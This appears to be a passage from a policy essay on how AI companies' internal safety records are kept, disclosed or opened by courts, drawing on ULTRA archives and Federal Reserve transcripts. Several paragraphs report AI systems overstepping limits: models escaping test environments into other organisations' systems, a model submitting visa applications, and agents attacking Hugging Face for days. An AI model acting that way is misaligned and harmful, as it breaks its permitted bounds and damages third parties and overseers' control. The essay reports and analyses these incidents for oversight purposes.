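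If the companies do this, they will add to their files an outsider's written judgement of the safety controls, addressed to the directors. Neither state law requires such a report. It would be more like an ULTRA signal than a system card is, because its readers would have to act on it.

The commitments are loose, however. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. They are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The listed commitments also do not include publishing the auditors' findings. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for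 external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter standards. The objection still matters to anyone who reads the reports later, because an auditor who had agreed to examine only a few controls could honestly give a favourable opinion, and the reader would have to notice what the auditor had not examined.

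The federal government also collects information from AI companies. In October 2026 its AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The government had also drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of advocates asked the President to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and outsiders could not read the companies' answers either.

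### Keeping a record and opening it

California and New York require AI developers to keep redacted passages for five years but set no date by which they must disclose them. After five years, a developer may delete the passages without anyone outside having seen them. If only a five-year rule had protected the ULTRA signals about Alam el Halfa, officials could have burned them in August 1947, thirty years before the first releases.

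The table shows how the two state laws treat the main kinds of record.

| Record | Who may read it | How long the developer must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework and transparency report | Anyone | No period set |
| Passages redacted from those documents | The developer | Five years |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The developer, the state office and other government bodies that receive them | No period set |
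| Reports of critical safety incidents | The developer, the state office and other government bodies that receive them | No period set |
| Full risk assessments, test data, minutes, messages and drafts | The developer | No period set |

In a state archive, by contrast, government papers are public property, and under the thirty-year rule they opened unless someone with the authority kept them closed. The ULTRA decrypts show how much that exception could cover. But a minister had to approve the longer closure, and members of Parliament could ask why papers were still shut, as Latham did about the "German Books".

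A company owns its papers, and they stay closed unless it decides to release them, a law compels it to, or a court unseals them. It needs no one's approval to keep them closed, so no minister has to answer for the decision. If the company fails or another firm buys it, the papers can pass to an owner who sees no reason to pay for storing them.

The government holds copies of the summaries and incident reports that developers send to state offices, so legislators could open them by changing the exemption that keeps them from the public. Historians would then have what the company chose to tell a regulator, which might leave out the company's internal disagreements.

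### What a developer may throw away

The duty to keep information for five years covers only what the developer has removed from a document it publishes under the act. If an AI developer made a cut like the one to Denning's signal, it would count as an edit to a draft, and neither state law requires anyone to keep drafts.

The same is true of the raw results behind a summary, a memo arguing against a release, or a message in which an engineer calls a test too easy. Both laws require a company's published framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but neither requires it to take minutes of the review. A company must comply with its own framework, so a promise there to take minutes and keep them for ten years would be enforceable. But a company worried about lawsuits has an obvious reason not to make that promise.

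Other laws may require a company to keep some of this material. American companies, for example, generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. This duty helps preserve records when a release has visibly gone wrong, but it does less to preserve records of decisions that nobody has challenged. Historians need both, because they need to study decisions that turned out well by luck as well as those that ended in disaster.

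SB 53 gives staff a way to put serious doubts on record. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates. It must also show the reports and responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

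If Denning had had such a channel, he might have sent his doubts to Pound's superiors in writing. But the California Legislature set no period for keeping these reports, and it exempted employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. The threshold for reporting is also high, so an engineer who merely thinks a test was too easy would probably tell a colleague instead.

### What outsiders cannot see

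Charnock and colleagues focus on models that companies use to shape their own research and systems, such as by writing code, generating training data and evaluating other models. They want developers to disclose how these models relate to the ones on sale, how much of the company's computing goes to running them, who may use them and which uses are forbidden.

A historian could use the answers to trace a flaw to its cause. If a model released in 2029 turned out to be dangerously flawed, the historian would want to know whether an earlier internal model had generated its training data, and whether anybody had checked that data. The company's system card for the 2029 model might describe every test accurately and still not show where the flaw came from.

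The paper also addresses the risks of disclosure. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy, or alert its competitors to a new training run long before the model comes out. News that one company had moved much of its computing to internal work could lead others to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only general summaries or redacted versions, and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. For facts about how models are related, they suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, as has happened with some system cards.

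This would help a regulator more than a historian. An evaluator who reads a file under a confidentiality agreement can judge the company's safeguards but usually cannot quote the file, so nobody else can check the judgement. Hinsley's readers had the same difficulty when he cited closed files. The paper also concedes that summaries cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation if regulators find its practices concerning. A memo can remain embarrassing for decades, long after the model has gone on sale and competitors have lost interest in its secret training run.

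### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers publish some information that no law requires them to disclose. The paper gives several examples. Anthropic reported that its staff's productivity had risen fourfold on average with a model called Mythos Preview. Before releasing the model, it also published test results, which included a large jump in hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

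Some companies have also let outsiders look for weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have found ways around unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. The internal papers that Anthropic showed METR concerned its Sabotage Risk Report, another voluntary disclosure. Such papers are better evidence than answers to an evaluator's questions because they were not written for the evaluator.

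Companies have also reported embarrassing events. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. On the reported facts, none of these was clearly a critical safety incident under SB 53. Such an incident must involve a death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceived its developer in a way that materially increased such a risk. The public might not have learned of these events if the companies had not disclosed them.

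These disclosures are evidence against the suspicion that companies publish only what flatters them. But the companies choose which incidents to describe and in how much detail, and outsiders cannot tell how many they left out. British officials had the same freedom when they went ahead with the ULTRA history and shelved the histories of SOE.

Redactions are also harder to check in a voluntary report. The state rules on redaction apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. If a company redacts part of a voluntary risk report, those rules do not require it to explain why or to keep the redacted text.

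### How far premise 4 holds

The fourth premise, that outsiders lack evidence comparable to the ULTRA papers, is largely true of historians, journalists and the general public. System cards and frameworks carry dates, but companies write them for outsiders, not for their own use. The summaries they send to state offices are also written for outsiders, and the public cannot see them. Auditors' reports to a board might be comparable, but the accord's signatories have only just agreed to commission them. The main exceptions are records that courts have made public.

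The premise is weaker for regulators and for evaluators such as METR, who see some of the internal material. Outsiders are also better informed than someone reading about Alam el Halfa in 1960, because they at least know that the companies test the models they have announced.

Evidence that is unavailable today may not exist to be released later. California and New York now require developers to keep certain records, but developers could delete all of them after five years. If the states decided to open those records after ten years, there might be none left.

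## What courts have made public about AI companies' decisions

Courts have made some AI companies' internal files public without any law on delayed disclosure. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's emails, messages and minutes, and can question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. Much of this material stays confidential unless a judge unseals it or a lawyer uses it at trial.

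These papers share some strengths of the ULTRA signals. Many are dated, and they were written to colleagues. They have also come out faster. Papers about a crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were public within about two years, while historians waited thirty-five years for the signals about Alam el Halfa. Outsiders can use such papers to test a company's decision as historians tested Pound's order to scatter convoy PQ 17, by comparing the first accounts with what people knew at the time.

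### What came out of Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded to enrich themselves. Musk also had a commercial interest in the result, since he owned a competitor, xAI.

In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman and the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The pages also included testimony from four people close to the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and then took him back: Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist; Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer; and the directors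 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025) had already described Sutskever's testimony in an article published in early November 2025.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April, and the court released exhibits as the lawyers used them. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) covers the exhibits from the first three days. Most are about how the founders set OpenAI up, who paid for it and who would control it.

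Two of the early emails concern safety. In October 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk should be the first members of a "Safety Board", which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The next month he proposed bylaws under which OpenAI could not release technology that might endanger humanity without the directors' consent. The emails are good evidence of what Altman told Musk he wanted in 2015, but not of what he did about safety reviews eight years later, when OpenAI had products to sell.

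Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive document, message or contract had appeared after two weeks of testimony. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 19 May 2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that nobody promised to keep the company a non-profit. They also said that Musk had attached no restrictions to his donations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A juror could accept both arguments and still think that Altman had misled his colleagues about safety, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about the safety board.

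### Did GPT-4 Turbo need the safety board's approval?

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. The dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. Murati says Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need the safety board's review. She says this was untrue.

The public heard nothing of this at the time. When the directors dismissed Altman on 17 November, they said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within five days, after employees protested. OpenAI then hired a law firm to investigate, and in March 2024 it announced that the firm had traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

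The story of the safety board came out a year later, when the Wall Street Journal printed an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to Windows Central's summary of the excerpt, Sutskever and Murati had been collecting evidence about Altman's conduct, including a screenshot apparently from Murati's Slack account. In the screenshot, Altman indicated that the legal team did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed review. OpenAI's top lawyer had contradicted him.

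Hagey also described an earlier incident, retold in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*) thought Hagey's account had definitively answered most of the important remaining questions about the dismissal.

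On 6 May 2026 the jury watched a recorded deposition in which the main witness, Murati, testified under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's view. Murati also testified that she had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model at issue as GPT-4 Turbo.

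Her answer makes the accusation more solid than it was in 2025, when readers had a newspaper's description of a screenshot, because she was the person Altman was talking to and she testified under oath. Murati runs another AI company, so she has interests of her own. But she did not use the episode to accuse OpenAI of building dangerous products, and she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her complaint that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

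Other witnesses add little. One section of Sutskever's 52-page memo to the independent directors accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him about it in October 2025, Sutskever agreed that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", he said, though at the time he had thought he did.

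McCauley repeated the accusation in her own deposition, but she was one of the directors who had received Sutskever's memo. She may have had other grounds for it, but if not, two of the three people who testified to it got it, directly or indirectly, from the third. Historians of the war faced the same problem with Winterbotham's stories.

Sutskever's concession was the closest OpenAI's side came to an answer. Eddy's questions established that Sutskever had written the memo without checking, but not that Altman had told the truth. It may matter that Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, although he stood by his view that secondhand reports are worth following up.

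Altman's reported answers are much less specific than the charge. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) describes his cross-examination on 12 May by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he said, "I believe so". When Molo suggested that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. Bloomberg reports no answer from him about the safety board.

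Even if Murati is right that the statement was false, Altman may not have known it was. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or taken a remark about a narrower point as a general clearance. Her "no" doesn't show whether he was mistaken or lying, and any judgment of Altman depends heavily on which it was. Historians of Crete face much the same problem with Freyberg.

The best evidence would be anything Kwon wrote to Altman before Altman wrote to Murati. A lawsuit is a poor way to get it, because companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice out of court. Kwon may also never have put anything in writing.

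A larger gap is that the argument has been about Altman's honesty and hardly at all about whether GPT-4 Turbo was safe to release. To judge its safety, an outsider would want to know what tests the staff had run by early November 2023, what those tests found, and what the safety board would have asked for. Musk's lawyers had little reason to look for test results, because they wanted to show that the jury should not believe Altman, and whether the model was harmless made no difference to that.

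Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified about the risk of a particular release, a version of GPT-4 that people in India were using before the safety board had reviewed it. She did not think that version was very dangerous, but she objected to skipping the review. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the Indian release was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Her testimony is more useful to a historian than much of the rest because she distinguished the breach of procedure from the danger, while an insider who wanted to hurt the company would have been tempted to conflate them.

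### Copyright, a killer's ChatGPT logs and a cyberattack

Other lawsuits have opened, or may open, different parts of OpenAI's files. In September 2026, documents became public in news publishers' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The case is about whether the companies were entitled to use the publishers' articles, so its files mainly concern how they obtained and used text. The files might help a historian trace a flaw in a model back to its training data, but they are unlikely to show why anyone judged a model safe to release. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs that they needed as evidence.

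A Canadian case comes closer to a safety judgement. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In December 2026 a court ordered the attacker's ChatGPT logs unsealed.

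The first published description of this decision came largely from the company that made it. The logs should let outsiders check part of that description by reading what the attacker typed before the June 2025 ban and judging whether it looked like a plan. They will have to disregard anything the attacker wrote later, perhaps from another account, because it could not have influenced the decision.

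The user's logs will not show how OpenAI's reviewers interpreted the conversations. The people who decided against calling the police may have read only a few passages picked out by an automated filter. Their own messages and notes, which are separate from the logs, would show what they read and how they interpreted it.

It is also hard to judge a threshold for reporting users to the police from one case. Suppose OpenAI bans a thousand accounts a year for violent content and one of those users goes on to kill somebody. Reporting all thousand to the police would have alerted them to the killer, but it would also have sent officers after 999 other people, many of them novelists or angry teenagers. Whether the threshold was sensible depends on how much the killer's conversation stood out from the others. Nobody will sue over the other 999, so a court is unlikely to make their files public, and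 those users would have good reason to object if it did.

California's suit over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is at an earlier stage. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and says it learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agents.

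Most of the rest is allegation. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. Ignoring the signs would be a very different failing from missing them. If an engineer saw an alert and a manager told him to carry on, the decision to continue was reckless. If the alert went to an inbox that nobody read, nobody decided to continue despite it, and the fault lies with whoever set up the monitoring.

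In the complaint, the Attorney General writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The admission itself is not public, so the figure rests on his account. Readers cannot tell what counted as a loss of control or how many of the incidents were trivial.

The complaint also suggests how little an investigator may get. California can issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. The Attorney General says OpenAI responded with publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is one side's account of the dispute, and companies often object to subpoenas they consider too broad. If it is accurate, California had obtained less of OpenAI's internal record with its legal powers than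 Musk did by suing.

### Which files a lawsuit opens

The parties to a lawsuit assemble the archive it produces. Their lawyers ask for documents that might help them win, then show the jury a fraction of what they receive. An archivist who takes in a department's papers also keeps files that help no one's argument, and historians often find those the most valuable.

The exhibits at the Musk trial reflect this. The Verge's list includes a building lease, four years of a charitable fund's rules, and papers about the cars that Musk gave to OpenAI's founders. These were relevant to whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. The exhibit that attracted the most attention was a text exchange from the 2023 crisis, which had nothing to do with the safety of any model. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and that her reply, "Sam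 this is very bad", inspired many memes.

Each side also tells the public which documents to look at. OpenAI put a selection of emails on its website to support its claim that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company himself. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyers gave him exhibits in which they had already highlighted passages, and Eddy had to state for the transcript that the highlighting was not in the originals. The emails are genuine, but a historian who relied on either side's selection would repeat the mistake of those who relied on wartime cover stories.

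What becomes public also depends on accidents of procedure. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of a second memo he had written, critical of Brockman, but had not handed it over. They said Musk's side had never asked for it, which Musk's lawyers disputed. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document at the trial, which let in wide-ranging evidence about his attempt to buy OpenAI's assets. Researchers may therefore know about one subject and not another because a lawyer did not object in time.

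For safety, the most important bias in these records comes from what people sue over. Musk's case was about money and control, the publishers' is about copying, and the other two followed a massacre and a cyberattack. People rarely sue over a release that went well, even if it did so only by luck. If every file comes from a disaster, the company will look more reckless than it is, because the files will include the warnings that somebody overlooked but omit the hundreds of false alarms.

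Many files stay closed because the parties settle before trial and usually have no further use for the documents. American tobacco companies, however, had to open their archives as part of their settlements. According to Big Technology, Musk raised the possibility of a settlement with Brockman the night before the Musk trial started, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. If they had agreed, the depositions unsealed in January would still be public, but no jury would have heard Murati's answer, and Campbell would not have testified about India.

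Court cases reveal little about companies that nobody sues. The OpenAI trial covered xAI only a little, even though xAI's owner, Elon Musk, brought the case. Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he avoided elaborating on xAI's status as a for-profit company, because its new parent, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares and the rules restricted what he could say. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but she called this her "speculative opinion", since she had worked only at OpenAI and the court had opened only OpenAI's files.

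## Whether the prospect of release changes what is written

The fifth premise is that promising to release records later would not spoil what people write in them. The ULTRA archive provides no evidence on this, because nobody at Bletchley Park wrote with a release date in mind.

Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In 1993 members of its rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their private meetings existed, and soon afterwards that the bank would release them after five years.

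### An accidental experiment at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee consists of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. From the mid-1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they also typed and filed a nearly complete transcript of each meeting. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open.

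Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman, had warned Congress against publishing the transcripts. He said that members tried out half-formed ideas on one another, and that if they had to worry about readers, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under pressure, the Fed agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and it later applied the same rule to new ones.

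Economists can use this episode to test Greenspan's warning, because the same people spoke first believing their words would stay private and later knowing they would be made public. The transcripts from before November 1993 resemble the ULTRA signals, and the later ones resemble the records AI developers would produce under a delayed-disclosure rule.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether members became less willing to disagree. Formal votes revealed little because the committee nearly always voted with Greenspan, so the study used what members said about his proposals in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Meade had coded 1,205 statements of position from the transcripts by whether the speaker accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one. Members voiced less dissent after 1993.

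A simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. If the economy became easier to interpret in the mid-1990s, members would have disagreed less whether or not transcripts were going to be released.

### More conformity and better preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the same years with software that sorts the words of each speech into topics. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, and analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. In the second, they respond to the chairman's view of what to do about interest rates. The table gives the average change after October 1993 from the earlier average.

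| Per member, per meeting | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | up 9.5% | up 29.9% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | down 15.7% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | down 29.4% |
| Numbers cited | up 53.2% | up 44.6% |

Each member had been making about 6.3 separate statements in the discussion of interest rates, and afterwards made about one fewer. Members also talked for longer, interrupted less and cited more figures. Some of the fall in statements may not be real, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have cut small interjections.

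Hansen and colleagues compared members with each other to separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy. Someone new to the Fed still has a reputation to make and should care more about future readers than someone with decades of service. If publication mattered, the newcomers' behaviour should have changed more.

The prospect of release led newcomers to cut back their questions and statements in the discussion of interest rates more than colleagues with twenty more years at the Fed, and to keep to a narrower range of topics. The estimated chance that they would go along with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points relative to those colleagues. Greenspan had predicted this conformity, though the rise in agreement with him was small. Hansen and colleagues ran the same test on Meade's own coding of dissent and found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically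 significant.

In the discussion of the economy, the newcomers prepared better. Their use of numbers rose more than their senior colleagues' did, by 48 per cent of the earlier average, and they raised a wider range of topics. Other members, including Greenspan, also took up the newcomers' topics more often. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990 and found almost no effects.

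The evidence of better preparation is indirect. Someone who expects readers may add figures to a speech to seem diligent, and a topic can spread through a committee without being important. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) compares interest-rate recommendations made before and after the change, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors differed from the chairman by at least a quarter of a percentage point in 29 per cent of cases. That share then fell by about ten percentage points, and the regional presidents' rate of disagreement fell by less than half as much.

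They then built a mathematical model in which the right policy is to raise rates in a boom and lower them in a recession, and estimated how often members recommended the right policy. In the model, publicity made members' advice worse in booms and better in recessions, but better overall. This result depends on reducing each choice to two options with one right answer, so it is weaker evidence than the counts of what people said.

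They attribute the improvement to members hiding their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. A regional president who always wants high rates may give better advice if he has to argue like a neutral economist, but the transcript will then mislead historians who want to know what he thought. Similarly, a manager at an AI company who wanted to release a model before a competitor did might write only about its test scores.

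The transcripts also omit whatever members said outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the regional presidents, who worked far from Washington and had fewer such conversations, and the main effects grew stronger. Private talks with Greenspan therefore do not explain the changes, but nobody knows how much frank argument moved from the meetings into private conversation.

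### What five years did and did not protect

Meade told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that the Fed chose a five-year delay so that members would not feel that somebody was about to read their words. The delay keeps the transcripts out of current politics. It also addresses another of Greenspan's worries, that financial markets would react to talk of possible future moves, because a trader gains little from a five-year-old discussion.

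The five-year delay did not protect members' careers. A governor's full term lasts fourteen years, and regional presidents serve renewable terms of five, so many members would still be in office, or looking for their next job, when their words became public. Hansen and colleagues think a rule with this delay affects behaviour mainly through members' concern for their reputations. Engineers who move between competing AI companies might have the same concern about a future employer.

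The Bank of England chose a longer delay and a smaller record. It had been taping its rate-setting meetings and deleting the tapes once the minutes were out. It then asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review its practices. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) recommended waiting five to ten years before publishing transcripts of the second day of each meeting, when members explain their votes. He advised against recording the first day, when they argue, because of the "chilling effect" on debate. The Bank accepted this and set the delay at eight years.

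Warsh had listened to recordings and interviewed every current member, but they had an obvious interest in keeping their arguments private. His solution protects the discussion by withholding it from historians, who will be able to read each member's prepared case but not any exchange in which one member talked another out of an objection.

Warsh became chairman of the Fed in 2026, and the Miami Herald quotes him as saying that the tape recorder "still looms large" there. Meade has wondered whether he will stop recording the first day of its meetings too, though she is not sure that anything is wrong with the meetings. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, instead thinks the Fed should publish its transcripts sooner to make members more accountable, according to *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026).

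### Google's disappearing chats

The Fed is in some ways an easier case than a company. Its members had little reason to fear lawsuits over what they said, and they could not turn off the tape recorder. A company's staff can avoid leaving a record by calling instead of writing, or by using a program that deletes their messages, and an opponent in court may use whatever they keep.

Google's chat program let employees turn off a conversation's history, so that its messages were deleted after 24 hours. When Epic Games and others sued Google over its app store, the company had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but it let employees decide for themselves which chats to keep. In March 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that Google had failed in that duty and had intended to keep the lost chats out of the litigation. At the trial that autumn, which Epic won, he told jurors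 they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google.

Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's case over Google's search engine, reached a similar view in August 2024. He was taken aback by how far the company went to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". Google had also trained employees to avoid words that might sound bad in a competition case. Mehta did not punish Google for the deletions, because he had already found against it on the main question and a penalty would not have changed that.

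Google's employees kept having frank conversations, but they had them where no record would survive. That is worse for historians than the Fed's stiff transcripts. But Google faced opponents who could demand its messages within months and use them to win billions of dollars. A rule that opened files after ten years, when most of the deadlines for suing had passed, would give staff less to fear, though nobody has tested how much less.

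People will also avoid an official channel when they know their employer keeps the messages, as employees of banks and brokers have done. American securities firms must preserve messages about their business. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that employees, including senior managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones, and paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $125 million. By late 2024 the commission had charged more than a hundred firms over similar failures and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

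### Copying in the lawyers

Companies can also write things down and still keep them from a court. Under American law, a confidential exchange between a client and a lawyer to get legal advice is privileged, so an opponent normally cannot demand to see it. The privilege covers the exchange but not the facts discussed in it. If a model fails a test, the company cannot hide the result by emailing it to a lawyer, but it can withhold an engineer's email telling the lawyer what the failure might mean.

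Attorney-client privilege gives staff a reason to copy lawyers into ordinary business discussions. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, the judge in a third case against Google, over its advertising business, criticised the company for misusing the privilege and for deleting records.

Attorney-client privilege has no expiry date, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that it ordinarily survives even the client's death. If a disclosure rule exempted privileged papers, a developer could keep its most sensitive risk assessments secret for ever by sending them through its legal department. If the rule covered privileged papers, staff might stop asking lawyers whether a release was legal, which would be bad for safety. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is about this kind of legal advice.

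### The accusation against OpenAI

In July 2026 the New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge in New York to penalise OpenAI in their copyright suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse OpenAI of deleting logs of ChatGPT conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its training data and in the chatbot's answers. These are the plaintiffs' accusations, not findings by the court.

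Even if the accusations are true, they are little evidence of whether OpenAI's staff write candidly, because the logs record customers' conversations. They matter more as a warning that a company can still delete records that computers make automatically. The company may also have a good reason to delete them. In 2025 a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, including some that users had deleted themselves, and OpenAI objected that the order invaded users' privacy.

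### Replies to the objection

Supporters of disclosure could accept that people write differently when they expect readers, but try to limit the damage by requiring particular records, so that staff cannot avoid a subject by writing nothing about it. Before releasing each model, a developer might have to record which tests it ran, the results, who objected and why the person in charge overruled them. The California and New York laws do not require a record like this.

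The Fed's experience supports this reply fairly well. Members prepared more thoroughly for the part of the meeting in which each had to describe the economy, and they became less candid mainly in the open argument that followed. A required statement of reasons is closer to the prepared description. Managers could still fill it with bland phrases, but if one wrote "none" in a section for objections, an engineer who had objected could later show that this was false.

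Penalties for destroying records have a more limited use. In February 2023, when Donato was already examining its practice, Google began to preserve the chats of employees it had told to keep evidence. But it already had a duty to preserve evidence, and Mehta's decision not to impose a penalty shows that a company can breach that duty and lose little. Penalties also do nothing about conversations that nobody wrote down, and heavy penalties may encourage people to telephone instead of writing.

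Another possibility is to protect people from liability for what they admit. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that are reported promptly. People have sent in well over a million reports, so the protection probably encourages reporting.

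This reply is less convincing for decisions about releasing AI models. Aviation researchers want to know what goes wrong in cockpits and don't need the pilot's name, but a historian judging a model's release needs to know who had seen the bad test result. Protection from lawsuits also wouldn't protect reputations, and the Fed's newcomers became more guarded without any threat of being sued. Legal protection might still persuade a company's lawyers to let engineers write things down.

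The prospect of release is least likely to change records that computers produce automatically. When a developer runs a safety test, its computers can log the model version, the questions, the answers, the score and the time. A bad score appears in the log whether or not the engineer expects a historian to read it. Staff can still choose an easy test, or decide not to run one whose result they would not want published, so a rule would also have to specify some of the tests.

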